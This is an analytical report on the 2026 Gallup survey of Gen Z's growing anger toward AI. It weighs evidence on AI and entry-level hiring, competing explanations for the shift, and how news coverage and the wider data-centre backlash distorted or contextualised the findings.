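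**Interest rates.** US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and higher borrowing costs can lead companies to hire less. In January 2026, EIG (2026), an American think tank, published a critique by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, who called the AI explanation flawed and proposed interest rates as an alternative.

The table gives their explanation little support, and the gap kept widening after interest rates stopped rising and began to fall. But the test may miss part of the effect. Its measure of sensitivity is based on interest-rate changes before 2020 and works best for industries that make goods, such as construction, while many jobs exposed to AI are in offices.

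**The end of the pandemic boom.** Occupations exposed to AI did unusually well early in the pandemic, probably because many of their workers could work from home. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), by Frank and colleagues, found that conditions in these jobs began to worsen before AI could have been the cause.

The payroll data show the same boom and decline. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed group rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed group. It has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points of that decline had reversed the boom by about November 2022. The other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–2019 level, which a return to normal cannot explain.

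Companies with remote staff may prefer experienced people because managers find it harder to train beginners who are not in the office. According to The Daily Upside, researchers at the New York Fed estimated that remote work explains 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since the pandemic. Among graduates under 29, unemployment averaged 3.1% in the three years before the pandemic and 3.7% between 2022 and 2025, so remote work would account for about 0.4 points of the 0.6-percentage-point increase. They also noted that the rise began before AI spread rapidly.

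The economists Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI and junior hiring became much weaker once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to the payroll data but found that AI exposure predicted the fall in junior hiring and remote work added little. Lambert and Schindler used job adverts and online professional profiles, and they identified junior staff by role instead of age. Either difference could explain the conflicting results, so remote work remains a serious alternative explanation for the fall in junior hiring.

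The gap halves when occupations with similar shares of graduates are compared, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. School closures in the pandemic may have left new graduates less well prepared, or demand for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may also be replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. The data cannot easily settle this, because graduates make up at most 35% of the workforce in every occupation in the least exposed group.

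Among occupations that seldom require a degree, young people's employment grew in those least exposed to AI and fell in those most exposed, so problems with college education cannot be the whole explanation for the decline.

**A weak market for all new workers.** *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank, attributes young graduates' difficulties to low hiring across the economy. Employers are hiring less and current workers are staying in their jobs, which hurts anyone looking for a first job. EPI points out that hiring is low in all industries, not just those that employ many graduates, and that the information sector, often considered exposed to AI, employs only 2.3% of young graduates.

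This is a good explanation for why young people as a whole are struggling, but a weaker one for why those in jobs exposed to AI have done worse than others of the same age. The information sector's small size also understates how many people work in exposed jobs, because banks, hospitals and shops employ programmers and clerks too.

Employers may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, a practice known as "AI washing". *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who argued that AI was a convenient scapegoat because until December 2025 it was not good enough to do the jobs companies were cutting.

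Such excuses cannot distort the payroll study, because it is based on counts of workers rather than employers' explanations. They could affect what young people believe, since far more young people hear about a company's announcement than see a table of employment by occupation.

### Comparing jobs within the same company

Trouble at particular companies could also produce the gap. If software companies ran short of money and stopped hiring, employment in exposed occupations would fall simply because those companies have many exposed jobs.

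To rule this out, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared different jobs within each company. Their model adjusts separately for every company in every month, which absorbs any change that affects all of a company's young workers equally. If a bank cuts its young staff by 10% across the board, the adjustment absorbs the whole cut. If the bank instead cuts young tellers by 15% and young security guards by 5%, the 10-point difference counts as evidence of a link between AI exposure and employment.

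This method produced the headline figure in earlier versions of the study, but its results have proved sensitive to changes in the data and methods. The economists have since improved how they match job titles to occupations and added newer data. With the original rules for choosing companies, the estimated fall in the most exposed group shrank from about 11% to about 5%, which could be due to chance. In the second most exposed group, the estimated fall grew from about 10% to 12%, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

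The study now leads with the simpler 19% comparison, which does not adjust for what happened at each company. *No Widespread Displacement*, a summary of the new version by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), acknowledges that the fragile estimates raise legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI has caused. It presents all of the results as descriptive patterns, not as estimates of AI's effect.

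### Whether the payroll sample exaggerates

ADP's sample overrepresents large companies and jobs exposed to AI, so the economists compared it with the American Community Survey, a large government household survey.

| Gap between most and least exposed groups, ages 22–25, 2022 to 2024 | Payroll data | Government survey |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | −13 points | −2 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23 points | −21 points |
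| Education, health and public administration | −7 points | +25 points |

The government survey's two-point gap for all industries could easily be due to chance. The two sources have very similar results for professional, information and financial services. Most of the difference between them comes from schools, hospitals and public offices, where exposed jobs for young people grew much faster than others in the government survey. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may also explain part of the difference.

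The evidence of a real decline is therefore strong for banks, consultancies and technology companies, but weak for the economy as a whole. Some young people who would once have joined a large company may now do similar work in a hospital or a small business outside ADP's sample.

### American studies that find little change

The Budget Lab at Yale, a research centre, studies the mix of occupations across the whole workforce. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the occupations exposed to it should shrink as a share of employment. In an article for Brookings, the lab's researchers reported that the mix had been generally stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. *One chart shows AI's jobs impact* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the lab's tracker still showed no major unemployment from AI in June 2026, and that the changes it did show were similar to those in the early days of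 the internet.

These results are compatible with the payroll study because young workers are a small part of the workforce. People aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of the payroll sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups, where their employment fell by 11%. As a share of all jobs in the sample, that loss is at most:

0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11 ≈ 0.6%

A change this size would barely show in the national mix of occupations, even if it made a first job much harder to find.

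Fairlie and Wu studied new graduates directly, using the government's monthly household survey. They looked at people aged 22 to 25 who had left education and whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so they compared June to August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years.

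Fairlie and Wu found no jump in unemployment among young graduates, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. People count as unemployed in official figures only if they have looked for work recently, so Fairlie and Wu also added graduates who wanted a job but were not searching. This raised the rate by nearly two points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. They found some evidence of a link between unemployment and jobs that people can do remotely.

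This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in the summer of 2026, but weaker evidence against gradual harm. If AI had already raised unemployment in 2024 and 2025, those summers would be a poor baseline. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but took a job in a café also counts as employed, so Fairlie and Wu would record no change, even though the payroll study would show one fewer analyst.

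Studies that compare employers have also found effects on beginners. According to *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum used job adverts to identify companies that had adopted AI and found that these companies had cut early-career hiring by 22% from 2023. However, companies that choose to adopt AI may have had other reasons to hire fewer juniors.

### France and Canada

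French data show a pattern similar to that in the American payroll data. In October 2026 France's central bank published a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues in *Generative AI*. The study found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI could do or assist with the tasks than in other occupations. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the reduction at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29.

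Yet the total workforce of companies that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that of other companies, possibly because fewer contracts ended, which would offset the fall in hiring. Remote work also complicates the French results. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports that the easier a job is to do from home, the easier it is to automate.

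Canadian evidence is more divided. A Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused a decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) reports that the unemployment rate among Canadians aged 15 to 19 exceeded 20% by mid-2026. Few people that age would be programmers or accountants even without AI, so their difficulties suggest a broader cause.

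The Bank of Canada did find that unemployed people in occupations highly exposed to AI had more trouble finding work than others, although people lost or left jobs at about the same rates regardless of exposure. The Logic reports that the gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers grew from an average of 2.2 points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 points in 2025. The bank's researchers cautioned that AI may not be the only cause.

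The two Canadian results can both be true. A general slump can reduce youth hiring across all occupations while AI, remote work or something else reduces it further in exposed ones. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), a review of research from several countries, concludes that the size of AI's effect on demand for junior workers and the reasons for it both remain unresolved.

### What was known when Gallup ran its survey

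Much of this evidence did not exist when Gallup surveyed Gen Z in late February and early March 2026. The most alarming figure available was a 16% relative decline in employment for young workers in jobs exposed to AI, after allowing for changes at each company, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in the November 2025 version of their payroll study. Yale's researchers had already found that the mix of occupations was stable, and the critiques by EIG and by Frank and colleagues had appeared in January.

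In an early Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. They could not tell whether recent trends came from AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, population changes or trade tensions with the United States.

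The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review published in February 2026, called the early evidence mixed. It cited national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear link between AI and total employment, and other research that suggested harm to junior workers in the United States and Britain.

The research available in early March gave young people good reason to worry about finding a first job in programming or customer service, but it offered little evidence that AI was already reducing overall employment.

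Later data strengthened the first worry. Measured the same way, the payroll gap grew by about four points in the 11 months to June 2026. Comparing the headline figures of 16% and 19% understates the increase because they come from different methods. The French and Bank of Canada studies also found the problem in hiring.

Other results since March have been more reassuring. Graduate unemployment eased and did not jump in the summer of 2026, and total employment at ADP's clients was still above its 2022 level. The gap has outlasted the rise in interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom, which strengthens the case that AI is responsible. But the comparison within companies, which in March seemed to rule out many other causes, no longer gives a reliable result for the most exposed jobs.

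## Explanations for the anger

Gallup did not ask respondents why AI made them angry, so every explanation for the nine-point rise is an inference from other evidence. Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski points to the shortage of entry-level jobs, while Gallup's report puts more weight on learning and skills. *Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z's trust in AI* (Stewart and Tanner, 2026), from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, blames a decade of lost trust in technology companies, along with worries about relationships, creativity and the environment. Young Americans may also be gloomy about everything, not just AI.

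A good explanation has to fit four results of the 2026 survey: excitement fell even among daily users, anger rose mainly among people who used AI less often, anxiety stayed level, and school pupils used AI more than adults did. It also has to involve something that changed after March 2025, because a worry that was just as common then could explain why some young people are angry but not why more of them are.

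### Entry-level jobs

Hrynowski told Axios that Gen Z is more "acutely aware" of AI's impact than a mid-career worker who is trying it out and does not feel threatened. He told The 74 that one of his "working theories" is that students close to graduation fear for the jobs they trained for.

Beliefs about jobs did change in the right direction. Gallup and Bentley University found that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in about the same year. But so many people already held this belief that its spread can't account for the whole rise in anger. Suppose that everyone who was angry also expected job losses, which is the most favourable assumption for Hrynowski's theory. The share of job pessimists who were angry would then be:

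2025: 22 ÷ 62 ≈ 35%

2026: 31 ÷ 75 ≈ 41%

At the 2025 rate of 35%, another 13 points of pessimism would add about 4.6 points of anger, half of the actual rise. The rest would have to come from people who already expected job losses and became angrier, perhaps because they had started looking for work. (The calculation combines anger among everyone aged 14 to 29 with beliefs among those aged 18 to 29, so it is only approximate.)

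Hrynowski's main evidence is that the oldest members of Gen Z are the angriest, but he did not say which ages he meant. Gallup's report has no table of feelings by age, so readers cannot check how large the difference is or whether anger grew most among the oldest. The evidence also only partly fits his theory. College seniors are usually about 22, while the oldest respondents were 29, and the payroll data show weaker employment in exposed jobs at ages 22 to 25 but not later. If anger peaks in the late 20s, trouble finding a first job is probably not the main reason.

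Daily users are another difficulty for the explanation based on jobs, since they need jobs too, yet the report calls their anger statistically similar to the year before. Hrynowski told The 74 that they had become "more angry", but he may have meant a small rise that the survey could not distinguish from chance. Daily users may also feel less threatened because they expect their skills to give them an advantage. One reader told The Up and Up that their generation had to learn AI "in order to survive (in the workforce)".

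Fear about careers should also make people more anxious, yet anxiety about AI rose by only one point. The jobs explanation works better if the anger comes from a sense of unfairness, because people usually feel anger rather than anxiety about what they think someone has done to them. Sam Hiner, the 23-year-old head of the Young People's Alliance, described such a grievance in Axios' *America's job market optimism gap is the worst in the world* (2026): "We're cutting the career ladder off at the beginning".

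Pupils' heavier use of AI is consistent with this explanation, because most of them are years away from a career. But they also have homework, which gives them more reason to use AI however they feel about it.

### How young Americans see the job market

Gallup interviews about 1,000 people in each of roughly 140 countries and territories for its World Poll. In 2025, 64% of Americans aged 55 and over said it was a good time to find a job locally, 21 points more than among those aged 15 to 34. In no other country were older people more optimistic than younger people by such a large margin. Worldwide, younger people were more optimistic, with a median of 48% saying it was a good time, compared with 38% of older people.

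The age groups that lost the most confidence in the job market also became the most concerned about AI. Among Americans aged 15 to 34, job confidence fell from 70% in 2023 to 55% in 2024 and 43% in 2025, a drop of 27 points. Over the same period, it fell by 15 points among those aged 35 to 54 and by six among those aged 55 and over. In Pew's surveys, concern about AI has risen most among under-30s since 2023 and has fallen among people aged 50 and over.

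The timing fits less well. More than half of the fall in job confidence had happened by the 2024 poll, before Gallup's first AI survey, which still found more excitement than anger. Gallup interviewed Americans for the 2025 poll from June 14 to July 16 (Riccardi, 2026, *Young Americans are more pessimistic about jobs than their parents*), so the poll can't show what happened to job confidence in the eight months before the second AI survey. Young people may have lost confidence first and begun to blame AI later.

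Benedict Vigers, who analysed the World Poll results for Gallup, told Axios that "a fair amount of sort of AI" was probably behind the decline. The decline was steepest among educated young people without full-time jobs, who compete for the junior office work that AI might replace. But a hiring slump from any cause would hurt the same people, and young Americans were even more pessimistic in the early 2010s, long before ChatGPT.

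Young applicants usually can't tell which cause is responsible either. Axios interviewed a 19-year-old student in North Carolina who had applied for 30 summer jobs and heard nothing from 25. When an employer doesn't reply, she can't tell whether it has bought AI software, stopped hiring or received too many applications.

### Learning and skills

Gallup's summary says that concerns about thinking and professional skills underlie young people's growing scepticism, though the body of the report says only that the two "may be" related. This is a weak explanation for the anger, because the survey found no clear rise in the share of Gen Z who expected AI to harm their own thinking or creativity.

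Differences by age also count against the idea that worry about learning explains the anger. Pupils use AI more than adults do, and fewer of them expect AI built for speed to make learning harder. If it did explain the anger, pupils should be the most alarmed, because they have the most learning ahead of them.

Young people could still be angry on behalf of others, since RAND found growing concern about critical thinking in general. A student about to graduate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told CBS News that younger members of Gen Z were "cognitively cooked" because they would grow up relying on AI.

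The skills explanation accounts for the fall in excitement better than the rise in anger. Fewer young people in 2026 believed that AI could help them work faster, learn faster or come up with new ideas. A daily user who gets less from a chatbot than she hoped may lose her excitement without becoming angry, which fits the results for daily users well. Brookings' *How Americans’ confidence in technology firms has dropped* warned in 2023 that free new technologies such as ChatGPT have "honeymoon periods" that often end.

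Gallup has the data to test whether disappointment explains the change among daily users. In 2025, it reported that 54% of daily users thought AI would help them come up with new ideas and 55% thought AI would help them search for accurate information. It has not published the same figures for 2026. If they fell as much as excitement did, disappointment would be a good explanation.

### Trust in technology companies

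Stewart and Tanner argue that young people judge AI companies by what they remember of social media companies. The survey behind the 2023 Brookings article, for which YouGov interviewed 2,370 Americans in 2018 and again in 2021, partly supports this. Average confidence in Facebook, Amazon and Google fell by 13% to 18%, more than confidence in any other institution in the survey, and the youngest fifth of respondents lost confidence fastest.

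Distrust grew quickly in the past year, which may help explain the sudden rise in anger. The slow decline in trust that began years ago cannot explain it by itself. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* reports that the share of all adults with very little or no confidence in large technology companies rose from 32% in 2025 to 41% in June 2026. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41%.

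This belief is rarer than pessimism about jobs, so it could account for more of the rise in anger. If everyone who was angry also had no trust in businesses, the share of distrustful people who were angry would be the same in both years:

2025: 22 ÷ 29 ≈ 76%

2026: 31 ÷ 41 ≈ 76%

On that assumption, the spread of distrust could explain all nine points. The overlap is surely smaller than that, and any angry people who trust businesses would reduce the effect. Distrust may also result from the anger, since someone furious about AI will probably tell a pollster that businesses can't be trusted with it.

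Distrust of technology companies fits fairly well with the finding that daily AI users feel better about AI than non-users do, because people who distrust a company have a reason to avoid its products. The 2023 Brookings analysis found a similar pattern with social media, whose users kept more of their confidence in technology companies. Distrust also fits with anger rising while anxiety stayed the same, since it gives people someone to blame without necessarily making them more afraid.

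People who avoid chatbots may also resent having to use them. The Walton Family Foundation reports that fewer than 20% of Gen Z would choose AI over a human for services such as tutoring, financial advice and customer service. Someone who never opens ChatGPT may still have to talk to a chatbot to cancel a phone contract. Such resentment would help explain why anger grew mainly among people who do not use AI every day.

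Hrynowski has suggested a similar link with social media. Many respondents were growing up when the US surgeon general, Vivek Murthy, called for a warning about its use. The 74 also mentions two jury verdicts against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, for harm to young people. The verdicts probably came too late to affect the answers, because they were reached in March 2026 and Gallup finished its interviews on March 4.

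### Relationships, creativity and the environment

Stewart and Tanner cite a September 2025 Pew survey in which 61% of adults under 30 expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively and 58% expected it to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. Both figures were about 20 points higher than among people aged 65 and over. They also report that 49% of Gen Z were extremely or very concerned about data centres' effect on the environment, compared with 37% of all adults.

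These worries could make people angry and lead them to use AI less. One young person told The Up and Up that they used AI to write practice problems for physics and calculus but tried to limit this because of the water it consumes. But Stewart and Tanner's figures come from single surveys, so they show that young people have these worries but not whether the worries grew between Gallup's two surveys.

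Fear for relationships is the hardest of the three explanations to reconcile with the differences in age. Teenagers are more hopeful about AI than young adults are, even though many have used AI companions, which are chatbots designed for friendship or conversation. Stewart and Tanner cite a Common Sense Media report in which 72% of teenagers had tried them. If fear for relationships were the main cause, one might expect the most anger among teenagers, since they see these products most.

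### Gloom about everything

The Axios-Generation Lab poll best supports the view that young people's anger is not really about AI. It surveyed Americans aged 18 to 34 from July 29 to August 4, 2026. According to Talev, 48% called the national economy "poor", 78% said it would be difficult to find a job, and 96% were concerned about the cost of rent, groceries, gas or utilities. When asked which party they trusted more to bring down the cost of living, 36% chose neither, more than chose the Democrats or the Republicans. Beschloss, the pollster, said respondents were "kind of thumbs-down on everything".

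AI was a partial exception. In the same poll, 71% said they were at least as comfortable with it as a year earlier. This can be consistent with Gallup's results, because the 71% includes people who disliked AI in both years, and up to 29% may have become less comfortable. If 29% had become less comfortable and 15% more, the difference would be 14 points, as much as excitement fell in Gallup's survey. Talev does not report how many became more comfortable. A person can also grow comfortable with using a chatbot while becoming angry about what employers do with AI.

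The poll also found that 27% believed they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI. Some may be wrong about the cause, but the belief matters more than its accuracy in explaining anger. A friend's layoff may make someone gloomy, or someone already gloomy may be quicker to blame AI for it.

General gloom would explain why excitement fell by a similar amount among daily and occasional users. It does not explain why anger rose mainly among people who do not use AI daily, or why anxiety stayed level. Gloom should also have made all the other answers about AI more negative, but it did not.

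Young people are also not gloomy about everything. In the Walton Family Foundation's *Voices of Gen Z* (2025), 77% believed they had a great future ahead of them, and Gallup still described Gen Z as generally optimistic in August 2026. Like many Americans, they may be optimistic about their own lives and pessimistic about the country, but that is narrower than general gloom.

General mood varies with age in a similar way to feelings about AI. According to The Up and Up's *The Gen Z Divide Widens* (2025), Gallup classed 56% of Gen Z students as "thriving", based on how they rated their lives, compared with 39% of Gen Z adults. The adult figure had fallen five points in a year, while students were doing better than any earlier group of their age in the series. If anger at AI also rose mostly among adults, their general mood may have contributed, but the fall is too small to explain much of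 the rise by itself.

### Separate causes for excitement and anger

The fall in excitement and the rise in anger probably have different causes. Daily users became less excited without becoming measurably angrier, and the best explanation is that they were disappointed with what AI can do for them. Disappointment may also explain much of the fall in excitement among occasional users.

Resentment about jobs and distrust of companies fit the rise in anger better than worries about learning do. Both grew at about the time anger rose, and many people probably feel both. A 20-year-old in North Carolina told The Up and Up that AI was "actively threatening our futures", both in the job market and through climate change. A poor job market and high living costs may have made young adults more willing to blame AI, but general pessimism explains too few of the results to be the main cause.

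Gallup could test these explanations by publishing more results from the two surveys and adding a few questions to the next one.

| Explanation | Data needed | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-level jobs | Anger in 2025 and 2026 by age, student status and employment | Largest rise among job seekers and students close to graduation |
| Learning and skills | Anger by expected harm to one's own and other people's thinking | Largest rise among those who expect harm |
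| Distrust of companies | Trust in AI companies, asked of the same people each year | People lose trust first and become angry later |
| General gloom | Feelings about AI, the economy and other technologies in one survey | Similar falls for other technologies, and little rise in anger among people whose general outlook did not change |

A breakdown by age might not settle the question on its own. If about 290 respondents in 2026 and 730 in 2025 were aged 22 to 25, the margin of error on a change in that group would be about ten points, so Gallup could not distinguish a 15-point rise in anger among recent graduates from the nine-point rise in the whole generation. Asking angry respondents for their main reason would be simpler, though people do not always know why they feel as they do.

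### Teaching and rules, or binding protections

Gallup's report recommends that schools provide structured teaching and make sure that AI builds pupils' skills instead of replacing them. It also recommends that employers explain clearly how they use AI and which decisions still rely on human judgement. Hrynowski told Walsh that it is better for schools to tell students what is appropriate than to leave them in "the Wild West".

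In 2025, 52% of pupils told Gallup that schools should be required to teach students how to use AI. The learning trials suggest that pupils' learning suffers less when they use AI for hints and explanations than when they use it for answers, so this teaching could be worthwhile even if it didn't reduce their anger. Schools and employers can start without a new law.

Gallup's evidence for clear rules, both at work and at school, is mostly about how often people use AI. Among Gen Z workers whose employers had "extremely clear" rules that did not ban AI, 55% used it for work at least weekly in 2025, compared with 13% of those whose employers had no rules. Employers that depend on AI have more reason to write rules, so the rules may not have caused the higher use. More frequent use also does not necessarily mean more trust. School lessons will not reach adults in their late 20s, whom Hrynowski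 seems to consider the angriest.

Stewart and Tanner call instead for binding protections for labour, intellectual property and the environment. They support programmes that teach people about AI but argue that Gen Z already knows the technology well and objects to its consequences. Technology executives have promised to cover their data centres' electricity costs and have softened their predictions of mass layoffs. Stewart and Tanner consider these voluntary steps inadequate because a company can abandon a promise when it becomes expensive, whereas a law also applies to its competitors.

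Protections make the most sense if the anger is about jobs, companies or the environment, because practice with a chatbot won't create vacancies or reduce a data centre's water use. Stewart and Tanner also point out that AI use is more common among workers earning $100,000 or more (34%) than among those earning under $30,000 (9%), so its benefits may go mainly to people who are already well off.

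However, they give no example of a law that restored young people's trust in a technology, and the effect of any law would depend on its details. Rules that make it harder to replace staff with AI would protect people who have jobs, but might make employers more cautious about hiring beginners. If high interest rates or remote work explain much of the weak hiring, AI laws would not fix it.

Governments and schools could do both, and researchers could test the effects. A school district could introduce lessons on AI in randomly chosen schools first and compare pupils' anger across schools a year later. Laws are harder to test, but if only some states adopt strong protections, repeated surveys could show whether young people's trust recovers faster in those states.

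## How the survey was reported and its place in the 2026 backlash story

News reports mostly gave the survey's main figures correctly. Mistakes were more common in the surrounding text, and most made young people sound more hostile to AI than Gallup had found. Within weeks, commentators were citing the survey, along with violent attacks, booed graduation speeches and fights over AI data centres, as evidence of a national revolt.

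### The first reports

The New York Times headline *Half of Gen Z Uses AI, but Their Feelings Are Souring* understates how common AI use is. About half of Gen Z uses AI every week, but about four in five use it at least occasionally. The Jerusalem Post, which relayed the Times story, quotes Gallup's Zach Hrynowski as saying that even a year earlier young people "weren't particularly positive about it". Only 36% were excited about AI in 2025, so the survey does not show a generation that once loved AI turning against it.

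Journalists differed in how they handled the cause of the anger. On April 9, Axios wrote that it "may be driven" by worse prospects for entry-level workers and credited the idea to Hrynowski. A week later, Nolan (2026), in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*, a Fortune newsletter, told readers that the changes were "driven, Gallup said, by fears" about entry-level jobs. One researcher's theory had turned into a finding. The 74 wrote that respondents were "citing concerns" about their cognitive abilities and professional opportunities, but Gallup never asked them for reasons. (The 74 discloses that the Walton Family Foundation, a sponsor of the survey, also gives it money.)

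The foundation published two accounts of the survey on the same day, with different emphases. Its press release stressed resentment and growth in use that had "slowed to a crawl", which fits the data as well as Gallup's "essentially unchanged" does. A second page, Walton Family Foundation's *Gen Z Sees AI as Part of Their Future* (2026), leads with the 78% of students who say AI should have a place in the classroom, a result that Gallup's report omits. The page also gives the share of students who use AI at least weekly as 51%, but that is the figure for all of Gen Z. Among school pupils, it is 56%.

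### What later articles got wrong

*Gen Z stuck in ‘AI paradox’* (2026), from the Daily Tribune in the Philippines, opens by saying that Gen Z uses AI "more than ever" but then reports that use is largely unchanged. Gizmodo's *Gen Z’s Use of AI Is Plateauing as Youth Feel Less Hopeful* errs slightly in the other direction by saying that use did not increase. The survey was too small to rule out an increase.

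The survey found that anger had grown but anxiety had not. Even so, The Up and Up said on April 9 that young people grow more anxious as AI becomes more pervasive, and Walsh introduced the results in Education Week by saying that both anger and anxiety were growing.

Hrynowski told Walsh that anger and anxiety were now "the most prevalent emotions". This is true of the four feelings that Gallup measured in both years, but curiosity was the most common feeling overall in 2026. Leaving it out makes Gen Z sound much closer to revolt, since half of them were curious about AI. Gizmodo correctly reported that curiosity came first, but it wrongly called anxiety common "regardless of usage". Anxiety affected 60% of non-users, compared with 28% of daily users.

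**Use and feeling.** The most serious error is in *Gen Z turning its back on AI isn’t irrational* (Lichtenberg, 2026), also published by Fortune, which says that the more young people engage with AI, "the worse they feel about it". Gallup found that daily users were far more excited and far less angry than non-users.

Lichtenberg's evidence is that excitement fell further among daily users than among non-users. In percentage points it did, by 18 against six. But only 10% of non-users had been excited in 2025, so their excitement could not have fallen by 18 points. As a share of what each group started with, non-users lost more:

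Daily users: 18 ÷ 62 ≈ 29%

Non-users: 6 ÷ 10 = 60%

The title is also misleading, because young people hadn't turned their backs on AI in the sense of using it less. Lichtenberg calls the results a verdict on schools, employers and the government. That may be a fair reading of young people's circumstances, but Gallup didn't ask respondents whom they blamed.

Comparing generations can similarly mislead readers into thinking that using AI makes people dislike it. Abrams (2026), in *The kids are right about AI*, a July Washington Examiner commentary, calls it noteworthy that young people use AI the most and are also the most opposed to it. Within Gen Z, however, the people who use AI least are the most opposed. Young adults can be more negative than older adults for many reasons, such as their position in the job market, even if using AI doesn't affect their opinion or improves it.

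### From a survey to a rebellion

*Gen Z Is Turning Against AI in an Incredible Way* (Tangermann, 2026), published by Futurism on May 1, used the survey as evidence of a "growing rebellion". The article understates the fall in hope by giving it as "nine percent". The hopeful share fell by nine percentage points, from 27% to 18%, which is a drop of one third.

Tangermann also quotes a former technology worker who told The Verge that almost everyone in her immediate peer group avoids AI. That may well be true, but people tend to have friends who share their opinions, and only 19% of Gen Z in Gallup's survey never used AI.

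Later in May, the newsletter writer Alberto included the Gen Z survey among the dozens of polls collected in *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data* (2026). The compilation is useful because it gives dates and sample sizes for most polls, but it mistakenly attributes the Lumina-Gallup finding about students who reconsidered their majors to the Gen Z survey.

Alberto concludes that every available measure points in the same direction, but even in the Gen Z survey, anxiety stayed level and Gallup found no significant change in concern about critical thinking. Alberto also argues that students oppose AI from experience, citing the fact that their use stayed high while their anger rose. That is surely true of some students, but 59% of non-users, who had the least experience of using AI, were angry too.

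### Events reported with the survey

The events that journalists most often connected with the survey appear in Nolan's newsletter and in a May Wall Street Journal article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima. Nearly all of these events happened after Gallup finished its interviews.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 24–March 4 | Gallup interviews Gen Z |
| March | NBC News polls voters about AI |
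| Early April | Someone fires 13 shots at an Indianapolis councilman's front door |
| April 9 | Gallup publishes *The AI Paradox* |
| April 10 | Someone throws a firebomb at the gate of Sam Altman's home |
| May | Audiences boo graduation speakers who talk about AI |
| November 3 | Midterm elections |

The councilman, Ron Gibson, had recently approved a data centre, and he found a note under his doormat that read "NO DATA CENTERS". About an hour after the firebomb attack, police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas outside the headquarters of OpenAI, where Altman is chief executive. The man was allegedly trying to break in with a chair. Two days later, police arrested two more people after someone fired a gun near Altman's property, though Nolan notes it was unclear whether Altman was the target.

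None of this can have influenced the survey, because respondents had answered by March 4. Local fights over data centres are a partial exception, since they began earlier. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 projects in 2025, according to Data Center Watch, a tracker of such disputes cited by To Vima. Some respondents may have had these disputes in mind when they said AI made them angry, but Gallup didn't ask about data centres, protest or violence, so its results cannot show how many.

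The survey may help to explain the booing that came later. At the University of Arizona, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt told graduates that AI would bring a change "larger, faster and more consequential than what came before", and the crowd booed. Alberto lists two other speakers who were booed, the record company head Scott Borchetta and the property executive Gloria Caulfield. The audiences included many people in their early 20s, an age group that other polls had found was growing more negative about AI.

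Still, boos are a poor measure of opinion. A few hundred people can make a stadium sound hostile, and nobody counts those who stay silent. Journalists are also more likely to report a speech that gets booed than one that gets polite applause. Alberto suggests that students at science and engineering schools may not have reacted this way.

### Violence, local opposition and general opinion

"Backlash" can mean a few violent acts, organised campaigns against data centres or a change in what most people think. These involve very different numbers of people and may have different causes.

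The violence involved only a few people. According to Nolan, the man accused of attacking Altman's home had a manifesto that warned of human extinction. The note at Gibson's door was about data centres. Both concerns differ from graduates' worry about finding work, which was Hrynowski's main explanation for the anger in the survey. Being angry at a technology also doesn't mean approving of violence. The accused man is young enough to belong to Gen Z, but one person's alleged crime is not evidence of how common his views are.

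Local opposition is much larger. Voters in Festus, Missouri, removed four city council members a week after the council approved a $6 billion data centre. To Vima reports that about 360,000 Americans belonged to Facebook groups against data centres by May, roughly four times as many as in December. That is only about one American in a thousand, and joining a group takes little effort. Campaigners can have a large effect without representing national opinion, because a few hundred determined residents can stop a project in one town.

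Polls provide better evidence about the wider public, and their results on data centres changed very quickly. Alberto's compilation includes polls by Change Research, by Marquette Law School in Wisconsin, and by The Washington Post and the Schar School in Virginia. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* adds a national comparison from December 2025 to July 2026.

| Poll | Opinion measured | Earlier | Later |
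|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research, US voters | Oppose a local data centre | 26% (March 2025) | 65% (April 2026) |
| Emerson, US voters | Oppose one in or near their community | 42% (December 2025) | 63% (July 2026) |
| Marquette, Wisconsin voters | Costs of large data centres outweigh benefits | 55% (October 2025) | 70% (February 2026) |
| Post–Schar, Virginia voters | Comfortable with a local data centre | 69% (2023) | 35% (2026) |

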